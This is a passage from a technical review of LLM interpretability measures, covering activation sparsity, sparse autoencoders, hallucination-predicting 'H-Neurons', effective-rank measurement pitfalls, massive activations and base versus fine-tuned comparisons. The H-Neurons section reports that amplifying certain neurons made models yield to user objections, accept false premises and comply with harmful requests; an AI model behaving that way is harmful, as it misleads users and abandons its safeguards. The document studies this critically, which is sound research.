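$$\text{FFN}(x)=W_{\text{down}}\big(W_{\text{up}}x\odot\phi(W_{\text{gate}}x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the block's input, $\phi$ is an activation function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector in the large brackets is the intermediate vector, and its coordinates are called neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 of them in each layer. Since $\phi$ acts on each coordinate separately, rotating these vectors would change what the block computes, so sparsity has a firmer meaning here than in the residual stream.

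The hidden state can be dense even when few neurons are active. Each active neuron adds its own column of $W_{\text{down}}$, scaled by its activation, to the block's output. That column has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B, so one active neuron can change every coordinate of the hidden state.

Older networks often used the ReLU function, which turns negative values into exact zeros. Current models mostly use smoother functions that produce small values. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) measures how many of these small values can be set to zero with little loss of accuracy. They keep a vector's largest entries until these account for a fraction $p$ of the sum of absolute values, and set the rest to zero. For the vector (0.005, 0.02, 0.5, 3) and $p=0.95$, the rule keeps 0.5 and 3, so the sparsity is 50%.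 Multiplying the vector by a nonzero constant doesn't change this result. They apply the rule to every layer at once and gradually lower $p$. "Critical sparsity" is the highest sparsity at which the model retains at least 99% of its original accuracy, averaged over nine tasks.

They tested 13 pretrained models from three families, along with their instruction-tuned versions. The table gives critical sparsity, in per cent, for seven of the pairs:

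| Model | Intermediate vector, pretrained | Intermediate vector, tuned | Input vector, pretrained | Input vector, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.2 | 50.0 | 28.5 | 32.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.1 | 84.1 | 50.8 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.4 | 45.0 | 28.1 | 29.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9 | 62.0 | 37.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.2 | 59.8 | 39.4 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.7 | 69.4 | 47.4 | 50.1 |
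| Qwen2.5 32B | 65.7 | 68.8 | 54.1 | 55.2 |

Larger models generally tolerated more sparsity, though the trend was uneven in the Qwen family. Critical sparsity also varied considerably between tasks. Between the pretrained and tuned models, critical sparsity of the intermediate vector rose in eight of the 13 pairs and fell in five, four of them Qwen models, although Szatkowski and colleagues describe the differences as consistent across architectures. The direction of the change can also depend on which vector is measured. In Qwen2.5 3B, critical sparsity fell by 11 points for the intermediate vector but rose by almost 5 for the input vector.

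They also computed effective rank, using Roy and Vetterli's unsquared weights. Effective rank as a share of the vector's dimension fell with model size, which fits the rise in critical sparsity. The gate's output, $\phi(W_{\text{gate}}x)$, had about the same relative effective rank as the intermediate vector, but it tolerated much less sparsity (53%, compared with 74%, in the pretrained Gemma 3 27B). Effective rank is therefore a poor substitute for measuring sparsity directly.

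Critical sparsity measures how well a model tolerates the removal of small activations, and a model that keeps its accuracy after the removal is still wrong as often as before. The result most relevant to reliability is that the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B scored modestly higher on TruthfulQA when Szatkowski and colleagues removed a moderate share of its activations. This result covers only one model and doesn't show that the model's naturally sparser answers are more truthful.

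### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few learned directions, called features. Researchers usually give it many more features than the hidden state has coordinates. A standard version computes feature activations $f$ from a hidden state $h$ and then reconstructs it:

$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

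Training minimises $\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most feature activations to zero. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature to work out what it might represent.

A hidden state can be dense in its raw coordinates but sparse in features. Neither coordinate of the vector (0.707, 0.707) is near zero, but an autoencoder that has learned a feature in that direction can reproduce the vector with only that feature active. We expect such features because of the hypothesis that models represent far more concepts than they have coordinates, with only a few relevant to any given token.

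The number of active features depends on the autoencoder as well as the model. Raising $\lambda$ lowers this number but usually makes the reconstruction worse. Some autoencoders keep a fixed number of features, such as the 64 most active, so every hidden state has the same feature sparsity. Researchers who use autoencoders to compare base and fine-tuned models therefore learn more from which features are active than from how many.

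### H-Neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) claim in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a model's feed-forward neurons are enough to predict whether it will hallucinate, or give a plausible but false answer. "Sparse" here means that their classifier uses few neurons, not that few neurons are active during a false answer.

The researchers sampled ten answers to each question from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured each neuron's contribution at each token of the answer itself, as the length of the vector the neuron adds to the block's output divided by the length of the whole output. They then trained a logistic regression on these contributions with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. They called the neurons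 with positive weights "H-Neurons".

The H-Neuron classifiers worked on new answers. For Gemma 3 27B, their accuracy was 83.6% on TriviaQA and 72.0% on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions absent from the training data. Classifiers using the same number of random neurons reached 65.2% and 61.8%. Across six models and four datasets, H-Neurons beat random neurons in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on questions about invented entities, where H-Neurons scored 43.1% and random neurons 50.6%. On the same questions, random neurons from Mistral-7B reached 80.9%, which suggests that the relevant information in Mistral-7B is spread over many neurons.

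Later work casts doubt on whether the selected neurons are special. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the procedure with some changes on two 4B models and also found that a few neurons could detect wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.81 for Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA. But 19 of the 22 neurons selected for that model across three datasets had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier left out, and an L1 penalty tends to pick one member of a correlated group more or less arbitrarily. Refitting the classifier on resampled data produced sets of neurons that overlapped by only 45–69% on average (the neurons in both sets as a share of those in either), and no neuron was selected for all three datasets.

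The classifiers also transfer less well to unfamiliar subjects. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested five models on six domains, including law, moral reasoning and code vulnerabilities. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.783 on the domain they were trained on but 0.563 on other domains. These results are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, because Gao's datasets all consist of short factual questions.

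Gao and colleagues also multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Amplifying them generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, give in to a user's objections and comply with harmful requests, though not with every increase in the factor. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", of which hallucination is one form. The four tests support a causal effect on compliance, but they don't establish that silencing the neurons makes ordinary factual answers more accurate.

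Cavus and colleagues tested this. Silencing the neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, and doubling their activations lowered it to 49.0%. In MedGemma 4B, a medical model, accuracy on BioASQ fell from 48.6% to 47.7% with silencing and 46.7% with doubling. They interpret the statistically significant effect of silencing as confirmation of causal control. But silencing neurons that cause false answers should raise accuracy, and a small loss from both silencing and doubling looks more like mild general damage. However, Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, so their sets may include neurons associated with correct answers.

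Fine-tuning seems to have little to do with the origin of H-Neurons. Gao and colleagues applied classifiers trained on instruction-tuned models to the corresponding base models, and every classifier separated right from wrong answers better than chance. In most of the models, the weights of H-Neurons also changed less during tuning than those of other neurons. Gao and colleagues attribute H-Neurons to the next-token prediction objective. They support this with theoretical work but did not test other objectives.

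### The activation variance-sparsity score

In *Layer Importance and Hallucination Analysis in Large Language Models*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2024) define a layer's activation variance-sparsity score as $\sigma^2/S$, the variance of its activations divided by their threshold sparsity. They don't give the cut-off used for sparsity, and the score is highly sensitive to scale. Making activations ten times as large multiplies the variance by 100 and cannot raise the sparsity, so layers with larger activations tend to look more important.

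An extended version is meant to identify layers that cause hallucinations:

$$\frac{\sigma^2+|\sigma^2_{\text{wrong}}-\sigma^2_{\text{right}}|}{S+|S_{\text{wrong}}-S_{\text{right}}|}$$

Because the formula uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether wrong answers are more or less sparse than right ones. Song and colleagues say that a large difference in sparsity marks a layer as a likely source of hallucination, but the formula puts that difference in the denominator, so a larger difference lowers the score.

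The paper's appendix defines the extended score a second way, as $\sigma^2(1-S)$ divided by a "hallucination propensity" of $\sigma^2/(1-S)$. The variance cancels, leaving $(1-S)^2$. This version of the score therefore measures only how few activations are near zero, and contains no information about whether answers are right or wrong.

In their appendix, Song and colleagues state as an axiom that hallucinations typically come from "high-variance but sparse activations". They report no sparsity figures for right and wrong answers that could test this. Their hallucination experiments use only a 24-layer version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. They select layers by the extended score and train them further with a contrastive objective, and accuracy on TruthfulQA rises from 0.335 to 0.459. The three comparison methods estimate the model's confidence or combine several of its answers, and none trains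 a different set of layers. The extra training could therefore explain the gain, regardless of which layers the score selected.

### Whether SFT selects features

Zhao and colleagues state that higher sparsity after SFT indicates "explicit feature selection", in which training prunes neurons that are irrelevant to the instructions. They give no sparsity values in their text and don't test this interpretation. Because they apply a fixed cut-off of 0.01 to hidden states, sparsity could also rise if the vectors became shorter or rotated, or if a shift in the average hidden state moved coordinates towards zero. They do find a shift in the average in the last five layers of OLMo 2 32B, where the base and SFT averages are up to 12 units apart.

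Even a real fall in the number of active neurons wouldn't show that SFT had discarded the irrelevant ones, because a neuron's activation is different from its contribution. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, measure the two separately. For neuron $j$, they multiply its activation by its column of $W_{\text{down}}$ to get a vector $u_j$, and compare this with the block's whole output $m$:

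$$\nu_j=\frac{\langle u_j,m\rangle}{\|m\|^2}$$

The values of $\nu_j$ add up to 1 over all neurons in the block, and a negative value means the neuron's contribution opposes the overall output. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 0.008 and a column of length 50, while another has an activation of 0.5 and a column of length 0.2. A cut-off of 0.01 counts only the first neuron as inactive, although the first neuron adds a vector four times as long as the second's.

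The critical sparsity figures also don't show whether SFT selects features. They rise after tuning in some models and fall in others, and they don't cover the SFT-only models that Zhao and colleagues studied. A proper test would be to identify the neurons whose contributions shrink after SFT and remove them from the base model. If SFT had selected features, removing these neurons should do little harm on the trained task and more on other tasks. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers would give a baseline for that harm.

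## Measurement choices that change the result

To compute the effective rank of a layer, a researcher must decide which token states to include, whether to subtract their average, how many prompts to use and how to format the prompts. These decisions can change the result by a factor of ten or more for the same model. If one of them differs between a base model and its fine-tuned version, the resulting difference in effective rank will look like an effect of fine-tuning.

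### Last token, average or all tokens

Averaging the token states in each prompt can greatly lower the effective rank. Suppose each token's state is the sum of two parts, one shared by all tokens in the prompt and one specific to the token. The shared part varies equally over 10 directions, with a total variance of 1. The specific part varies equally over 1,000 other directions, with a total variance of 9. Given enough prompts, a matrix of last-token states has an effective rank of about 873, and so does a matrix of all tokens from all prompts. If each prompt has 100 tokens and their specific parts are independent, averaging them cuts the specific part's variance by a factor of 100, and the effective rank falls to about 19.

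With averaging, the result also depends on prompt length. For prompts of 400 tokens, the effective rank in this example would be 12. Last-token matrices avoid this but depend on which token comes last. If half the prompts end in a question mark and half in a full stop, some of the measured spread comes from the difference in punctuation.

### Centring

Centring, which means subtracting the average row, matters most when all the hidden states point in roughly the same direction. Suppose the average state has length 10, and individual states typically lie a distance of 1 from it, with the deviations spread evenly over 100 directions. The effective rank is then 1.1 without centring and 100 with it.

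Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Representation Matter?*, do not subtract the average from the hidden states, while Li and colleagues and *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* use centred states, from which the average has been subtracted. The choice affects comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning because training can move the average, as Zhao and colleagues found for OLMo 2 32B. This shift can change the uncentred effective rank even if the states are spread around their average exactly as before.

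### The number of rows

Effective rank can't exceed the number of rows or the hidden dimension, whichever is smaller, so 100 prompts with one row each can't give a value above 100 (or 99 after centring).

The number of rows also matters well below this limit. If the rows are independent and normally distributed around zero, the participation ratio measured from $N$ rows is approximately

$$\text{PR}_N\approx\frac{N\cdot\text{PR}}{N+\text{PR}},$$

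where PR is the value for unlimited data. Two models with true values of 500 and 1,000 would score 83 and 91 with 100 prompts, and 476 and 909 with 10,000. Unequal samples are worse, because they create differences that don't exist. A model with a true value of 500 scores 250 with 500 prompts and 333 with 1,000, so a researcher who used more prompts for the fine-tuned version would report a rise of a third. For very compact states the problem almost disappears: a true value of 20 comes out as 19.6 with 1,000 prompts. Effective rank usually needs more data than the participation ratio because it gives more weight to minor directions.

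Li and colleagues say their measures require about 10,000 samples, but they don't derive that figure. They used 15,000 text sequences of up to 512 tokens. When they varied the number and length of sequences for OLMo 2 1B, the measures rose and fell at the same stages of pretraining each time. This is good evidence for the shape of a curve over training, but not for the exact size of a difference between two checkpoints.

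### Prompt length and subject

Longer prompts tend to have higher prompt entropy, and dividing by the maximum, $\ln N$ for $N$ tokens, doesn't fully correct for this. If a text's tokens use ten directions equally, the normalised entropy is 0.59 for 50 tokens and 0.37 for 500. Skean and colleagues found in tests with random tokens that normalised entropy still grew with length, though less than proportionally. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe it as theoretically independent of length.

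Skean and colleagues also show how an average over prompts can mislead. In the middle layers of the transformers they tested, prompts from a medical chatbot dataset fell into two groups, one high-entropy and one low-entropy, so few prompts had entropy near the average. Wikipedia text showed no such pronounced split. The researchers checked whether prompt length, difficulty or overlap with the training data explained the groups, and none did. If a change in training moved some prompts from one group to the other, the average would shift as though every prompt's entropy had changed slightly.

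### The chat template

A chat template surrounds the user's text with markers that show whose turn it is, and often adds a default instruction. Developers train assistants on templated text, but the markers may be rare in a base model's training data. Researchers comparing the two must therefore choose between giving both models the same input and giving each the kind of input it was trained on.

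The chat template can change both token averages and last-token states. If it puts the same 30 tokens before each 10-token question, those 30 make up three quarters of the tokens averaged, and their states are identical in every prompt because no token attends to later ones. The template also usually makes every prompt end in the marker that opens the assistant's turn, rather than in different words or punctuation marks, so last-token states may be more alike for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning.

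### Normalisation and numerical precision

Some researchers scale every row to the same length before they compute the Gram matrix, so that long hidden states don't dominate. Effective rank then depends only on the directions of the states, so it would stay the same if fine-tuning changed only their relative lengths.

Results can also depend on whether the software saves hidden states before or after normalisation. For Llama-type models, the Transformers library returns the last layer's states after the model's final normalisation but the earlier layers' states before normalisation. A jump in a measure at the last layer can therefore come partly from the software.

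Numerical precision matters most when some values are very large. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 512 and 1,024 are 4 apart. Rounding can therefore change a coordinate near 1,000 by up to 2, which may exceed the whole range of an ordinary coordinate. Forming $ZZ^\top$ loses more precision because it squares the singular values. Singular values of 1,000 and 0.1 become eigenvalues of 1,000,000 and 0.01, a ratio too large for 32-bit arithmetic to resolve reliably. Errors in the small eigenvalues hardly affect entropy, but they can distort the decay exponent α-ReQ, which is fitted to small eigenvalues as well as large ones.

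### Massive activations

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sun and colleagues identified massive activations in 2024, single coordinates that exceed typical values by factors of a thousand to a million. These large values occur mostly at delimiters and at the beginning-of-text token, and they hardly depend on what the text is about.

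One such token can determine the effective rank of a whole prompt. Take a prompt of 1,000 tokens whose states are all perpendicular, and let the first state be about 95 times as long as each of the others. The first direction then has 90% of the total, and the other 999 share the remaining 10% equally:

$$S_1=-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{999}=0.09+0.92\approx1.02,\qquad e^{S_1}\approx2.8$$

The participation ratio is 1.2. If the researcher leaves out the first token, both measures are 999. (The 90% here is a share of squared length. Centring barely changes it, for reasons explained below.)

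Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first state, $R$ the total squared length of the others, and $a$ a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the others align with the first. Projecting every state onto the first state's direction gives a total of $M+aR$, so the largest eigenvalue must be at least that big. Its share of the total is therefore at least

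$$p=\frac{M+aR}{M+R}.$$

The entropy is highest when the other directions share the remainder equally, as in the example. If $M$ is much larger than $R$, the share approaches 1 and the entropy approaches 0, regardless of the other tokens' hidden states.

They also tested the effect by intervention. In Llama 3 8B, they removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the beginning-of-text token. The token's state then stayed at most twice as long as the other tokens' states, and entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. They give these figures in bits but label the plotted quantity "normalized entropy". In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activations develop in several stages, and entropy recovered fully only when they removed all of them.

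This is strong evidence that massive activations cause the drop in entropy. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also interpret the drop as the model compressing its input, but entropy alone can't establish that. In the worked example, the other 999 states are as spread out as they can be, and the effective rank is small only because of the first token. Leaving that token out of the matrix, without changing the model, would show how much the remaining states had been compressed.

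Similar entropy curves for different kinds of text have the same ambiguity. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found similar curves for mathematics, code and web text, and take this as support for a mechanism that doesn't depend on the input. But the first token can't attend to later tokens, so its state is the same in every text that begins with the same token. A measure dominated by that state will be stable across these kinds of text even if the other tokens' states differ a great deal.

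How much the first token matters depends on the choice of rows and on centring:

| Rows | Role of a massive first token | Effect of centring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All tokens of one prompt | One very long row | Removes only 1% of its squared length in a 100-token prompt |
| Average over each prompt's tokens | Adds the same direction to every row | Removes it if all prompts are equally long |
| Last token of each prompt | Not included | None |

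If prompts differ in length, averaging over tokens introduces variation that centring can't remove. A first-token state with norm 1,000 contributes 20 to the average of a 50-token prompt but only 5 to that of a 200-token prompt. The matrix then has a large spread along a direction that reflects only prompt length.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) investigates the origin of massive activations, mainly in Llama and Qwen models. It reports that they appear only in intermediate layers and that the model's internal normalisation turns the affected states into sparse, nearly constant vectors. For example, if a hidden state has one coordinate of 1,000 and 4,095 coordinates of 1, dividing it by its root mean square, 15.7, leaves one coordinate of 64 and shrinks the others to 0.06. The measured sparsity at such a token therefore depends heavily on whether the researcher saves the state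 before or after normalisation.

According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. This description fits Llama 3 8B better than it fits the models in which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found several stages. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces massive activations to a single channel in one feed-forward block. When the channel's value is extreme enough, the block's output resembles certain columns that already contain the massive pattern. The paper also argues that an earlier explanation from 2026 holds for only a few models.

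If one channel controls the massive activations, fine-tuning could change the effective rank of many later layers by slightly altering how one block responds to one token. A researcher who saw only the layer-wide numbers might mistake this for a reorganisation of the whole network.

### Sensitivity tests on eight models

*Latent Performance Profiling* contains the most systematic tests of how these choices affect effective rank and participation ratio. It covers eight instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. By default, it pools every token from 100 prompts, centres the states of the last layer, and takes each measure's maximum over prefixes of different lengths. The table shows how well the order of the models agrees between settings, as a rank correlation:

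| Comparison | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 prompts with 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 100 prompts with 1,000 | at least 0.98 | at least 0.98 |
| Pairs of datasets (Alpaca, Dolly, WikiText) | 0.88 to 1.00 | 0.67 to 0.86 |
| Outlier dimensions clipped or not | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean or median with maximum | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.95 to 0.98 |
| Minimum with maximum | −0.31 | 0.64 |

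With eight models, a correlation of 0.98 means that two adjacent models have swapped ranks, so 100 prompts were enough to rank these models. This is consistent with the figure of 10,000 from Li and colleagues, because 100 prompts of 100 tokens supply 10,000 rows when every token counts, but only 100 when each prompt contributes its last token. Tokens from the same prompt are related, however, so those 10,000 rows contain less information than the last tokens of 10,000 separate prompts.

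The values were less stable than the models' rankings. Participation ratios differed by up to a factor of three between datasets, and Qwen-14B's fell from 0.007 to 0.004 as the number of prompts grew beyond 100. Effective rank generally rose with context length, while the participation ratio rose for some models and fell slightly for Qwen-14B. The models' order was largely the same for contexts of 100 tokens or more.

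The paper describes the result for the minimum as a reversal of the effective-rank order. A complete reversal would give a correlation of −1, and −0.31 with eight models is hard to distinguish from no relationship. The maximum and the minimum still rank the models very differently. The divisor that keeps effective rank between 0 and 1 may contribute to this difference, because with short prefixes it can depend on the number of tokens instead of the hidden dimension.

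For the outlier test, the researchers clipped the five dimensions with the highest variance at three standard deviations. The top dimension had only about 9% of the variance on average, and 17% at most. If the dominant direction in the worked example had 9% of the variance instead of 90%, the effective rank would be 726 instead of 2.8, so it isn't surprising that clipping made little difference.

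The test is less informative about layers with massive activations, such as the middle layers, where the same paper finds nearly all the variance in one direction. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates reaches 10,000 at one token in every hundred, while the others have a standard deviation of 1. The large values inflate that coordinate's standard deviation, so clipping at three standard deviations only reduces its share of the variance from 99.6% to about 96%. Leaving out the affected tokens reduces the share much more.

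These tests compare models that vary widely in size and design. A base model and its fine-tuned version are usually much more alike, so a difference between them could be smaller than the shifts caused by changing the dataset. The paper didn't test base models or the effects of chat templates and numerical precision, so its stable rankings don't show that comparisons before and after fine-tuning are equally stable.

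### A protocol for comparing a base and a fine-tuned model

1. Give both models identical token sequences, including the same beginning-of-text token. Their own answers differ in length and style, so a study of generated answers should run both models over both sets of answers.

2. Test the chat template separately, by measuring each model with and without it. Suppose the base model has an effective rank of 100 on plain text and the fine-tuned model 80 on templated text. If the base model also scores 82 with the template, and the fine-tuned model 98 without it, the template explains most of the difference.

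3. Use the same number of prompts and the same prompt lengths for both models. Repeat the measurement with half the prompts, and add more if the result changes noticeably. With last-token states, 10,000 prompts is a sensible starting point.

4. Save the states at the same point relative to normalisation and run both models at the same precision. Compute the eigenvalues in 64-bit arithmetic, and report results with and without centring.

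5. Report results with and without outliers. Find the tokens whose states are, for example, more than ten times the median length in either model, and leave the same tokens out of both matrices. Do the same for outlier coordinates.

6. Estimate uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, since tokens from one prompt aren't independent. Sampling with replacement is risky here: 1,000 draws from 1,000 prompts include only about 632 different ones, which lowers the measured rank. It is safer to draw half the prompts without replacement many times, use the same draws for both models, and look at how the difference between the models varies. With half the prompts the variation approximates that of the full sample, provided that the sample is large enough for the rank to have levelled off.

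7. Repeat the fine-tuning with several random seeds, because resampling prompts reveals nothing about how much training runs differ. Li and colleagues used five seeds for their SFT experiments on OLMo 2 1B, but they report the variation only for loss and for how often a judge preferred the model's answers. Their effective-rank curves for the stages of post-training come from a single series of checkpoints.

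8. Fine-tune a control copy of the base model on neutral data, such as ordinary text from the pretraining mixture, with the same number of tokens and the same learning rate. If its effective rank changes as much as that of the instruction-tuned model, further training of any kind may be enough to explain the change.

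## How the measures vary with depth before and after SFT

In many transformers, prompt entropy drops in the middle layers and recovers towards the end. One study finds that effective rank is also lowest in the middle layers, but another finds that it is highest there. In the clearest available comparison, SFT changes the hidden states, mainly in the last layers, but barely changes how these measures vary with depth. The studies that test performance measure accuracy, so their results don't directly concern calibration or honesty.

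### The mid-layer dip in prompt entropy

Skean and colleagues measured prompt entropy on Wikipedia text at every layer of three kinds of model. In Pythia 410M, a transformer trained to predict the next token, entropy dips markedly around the middle layers. In BERT, a transformer whose tokens attend to both earlier and later ones, entropy stays high throughout. In Mamba 370M, a state-space model that carries a running summary of the text from token to token instead of using attention, entropy varies less across layers than in Pythia.

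Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the larger ones have a deeper dip in prompt entropy in the middle layers. The dip develops during training. In Pythia 410M, middle-layer entropy falls steadily across checkpoints, while entropy in the first layers changes little after the initial phase.

Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict each element from the ones before it. They support this with AIM, an image model that predicts the patches of a picture in order and has a similar dip. But Mamba also learns to predict the next token, and its curve is much flatter, so the training objective can't be the whole explanation.

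Massive activations are a better-tested explanation for the dip, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed most of it in Llama 3 8B by suppressing a single massive activation. They also propose that models mix information broadly in the early layers, compute in a compressed form in the middle layers and refine their predictions in the final layers. Their experiment supports massive activations as the cause of the dip, but it doesn't test whether the layers work in these three stages.

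Skean and colleagues also measured entropy inside each layer and found only mild compression in the normalised inputs and in what the blocks compute. The sharp drop appeared after the model added a block's output to the residual stream, and they suggest that this addition filters out noise. However, a massive activation would produce the same pattern without any filtering. One massive state can dominate the matrix in the residual stream, but not after normalisation, which gives all token states a similar length.

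### Intermediate layers as text embeddings

Skean and colleagues also tested each layer's states as text embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts) on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. Choosing the best of many layers after seeing the scores exaggerates the gain somewhat, but it wouldn't explain why the best layers tend to lie at similar depths.

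The advantage appeared in Mamba too, despite its flatter entropy curve. A deep dip is therefore not necessary for good intermediate embeddings.

For Pythia 410M, Skean and colleagues report strong associations between task scores and all their measures. They use distance correlation, which can detect curved relationships but runs from 0 to 1, so it doesn't show whether higher or lower entropy goes with better scores. The data points are layers of a single model, and two quantities that both change smoothly with depth will usually be associated, even if neither affects the other. The strongest associations were for measures other than entropy, including curvature (how sharply the states turn from one token to the next) and two measures of how well an altered text still matches the original.

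*Does Representation Matter?*, an earlier paper by Skean and colleagues, reports a correlation of −0.43 between prompt entropy in the intermediate layers of Llama 3 8B and performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Higher entropy tended to go with lower scores. They call the correlation strongly negative, but it accounts linearly for only about 18% of the variance in scores.

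### Effective rank in base and SFT models

Further training can raise or lower prompt entropy. Skean and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B with two versions adapted for text embedding, and found higher entropy in the version trained without labels and lower entropy in the one that also had supervised training. Both adaptations also changed the architecture by letting tokens attend to later ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. They also found higher and less variable entropy in Qwen2.5-Math than in Qwen2.5. They attribute this to training on worked reasoning, but the maths model also had extra pretraining.

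Zhao and colleagues make a cleaner comparison, using the released base and SFT versions of OLMo 2 at 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B parameters, and of Mistral-7B. They compute effective rank from uncentred matrices with one averaged hidden state per prompt, for seven datasets that include MMLU, Wikipedia text, HumanEval code problems and GSM8K school mathematics problems. They report 1,000 prompts per dataset, but some datasets are smaller, which lowers the maximum possible rank. HumanEval, for example, has 164 problems.

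After an initial change between the embeddings and the first layer, effective rank stays near its peak through the middle layers, then falls sharply in roughly the last fifth of the layers. In OLMo 2 13B, the normalised value drops at least fivefold, from about 0.05 in the middle layers to below 0.01 at the end. Zhao and colleagues don't state what they divide by to normalise it. Effective rank would fall from about 50 to below 10 if they divide by the number of prompts, or from about 256 to below 51 if they divide by the hidden dimension of 5,120.

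Zhao and colleagues interpret the plateau as a stable, high-dimensional basis for reasoning and the final drop as compression that prepares the output, but they don't test either interpretation. Because they don't centre the matrices, a growing average state could also cause the drop. For example, if the states vary equally over 200 directions around their average, and the average's share of the total squared length rises from 40% to 75%, the uncentred effective rank falls from 47 to 6.6 even though the spread around the average hasn't changed.

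Effective rank varies with depth in nearly the same way in the base and SFT models. This is the most direct evidence that SFT preserves the pattern, but curves that look close can still have large relative differences where the values are small. On an axis from 0 to 0.05, a fall from 0.008 to 0.004 looks minor even though it halves the effective rank.

The text states in general terms that the base and SFT curves move together, but it gives no figures for the gap between them and no separate results for prompt entropy, dataset entropy or sparsity. Readers have to rely on the plots for anything more specific.

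### Direct similarity between base and SFT states

Two models can have the same effective rank and still organise prompts differently. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) detects this by comparing how similar each pair of prompts is in one model with how similar the same pair is in the other. Let $\tilde K^{b}$ and $\tilde K^{s}$ be the Gram matrices of the base and SFT states after centring. Then

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}\tilde K^{b}_{ij}\tilde K^{s}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}(\tilde K^{b}_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}(\tilde K^{s}_{ij})^2}}.$$

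A value of 1 means that the two patterns of similarities are the same apart from overall scale, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. Rotating all the states or doubling their lengths does not change the value.

For example, suppose four prompts have states 1, 1, −1 and −1 along a single direction in the base model, and 1, −1, 1 and −1 in the SFT model. Effective rank is 1 in both models, but CKA between the two models is 0. The first prompt has the same state as the second in the base model and the same state as the third in the SFT model.

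In OLMo 2 32B, Zhao and colleagues found that CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. CKA removes the averages, so it doesn't measure the shift in the average state over the last five layers. The size of that shift is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the average states, since hidden states generally get longer with depth.

Zhao and colleagues say that a CKA far below 1 would indicate substantial restructuring. By that standard, a value of 0.94 means that even the last layer has changed only modestly. They report that the differences are statistically significant across random seeds (p < 0.01). But each released SFT checkpoint comes from one training run, so this doesn't show how much the result would vary if the developers repeated the training.

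CKA can also miss changes in minor directions, because squaring the entries gives the largest eigenvalues most of the influence. Suppose ten directions each hold 5% of the variance, and the other half is spread evenly over 400 others. SFT could replace all 400 with new ones and CKA would still be about 0.98. Models can rely on minor directions, as the deletion tests by Li and colleagues showed, so a high CKA in the middle layers doesn't show that SFT left everything useful there unchanged.

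Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) found in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* that a few directions dominate CKA in practice. They compared the last-token states of neighbouring layers in LLaMA2-7B-Chat. Changes in CKA closely followed changes in the top three directions on four of five datasets, and in the top four on the fifth.

### Where SFT changes the weights and where training helps

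Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models themselves and measured how much the attention weights changed in each layer. In OLMo 2 13B, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers and rose after the midpoint to more than 0.10 in the last. Layers with larger weight changes tended to have lower cosine similarity between base and SFT states (r = −0.79). Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training signal is strongest near the output and weakens as it travels back through the earlier layers.

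This correlation is weak evidence that the weight changes in a layer cause the changes in hidden states at that layer. Both increase with depth, and each hidden state also reflects the changes to all earlier layers. Base and SFT states could therefore differ more in later layers even if training changed every layer by the same amount.

Zhao and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between the base and SFT models to see how performance changed. On MMLU, replacing the first fifth of OLMo 2 13B's layers lowered accuracy by 0.001, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. These differences amount to one, two and three answers per 1,000 questions. They report a similar trend in other models and datasets, but effects this small can't establish that the middle layers matter more.

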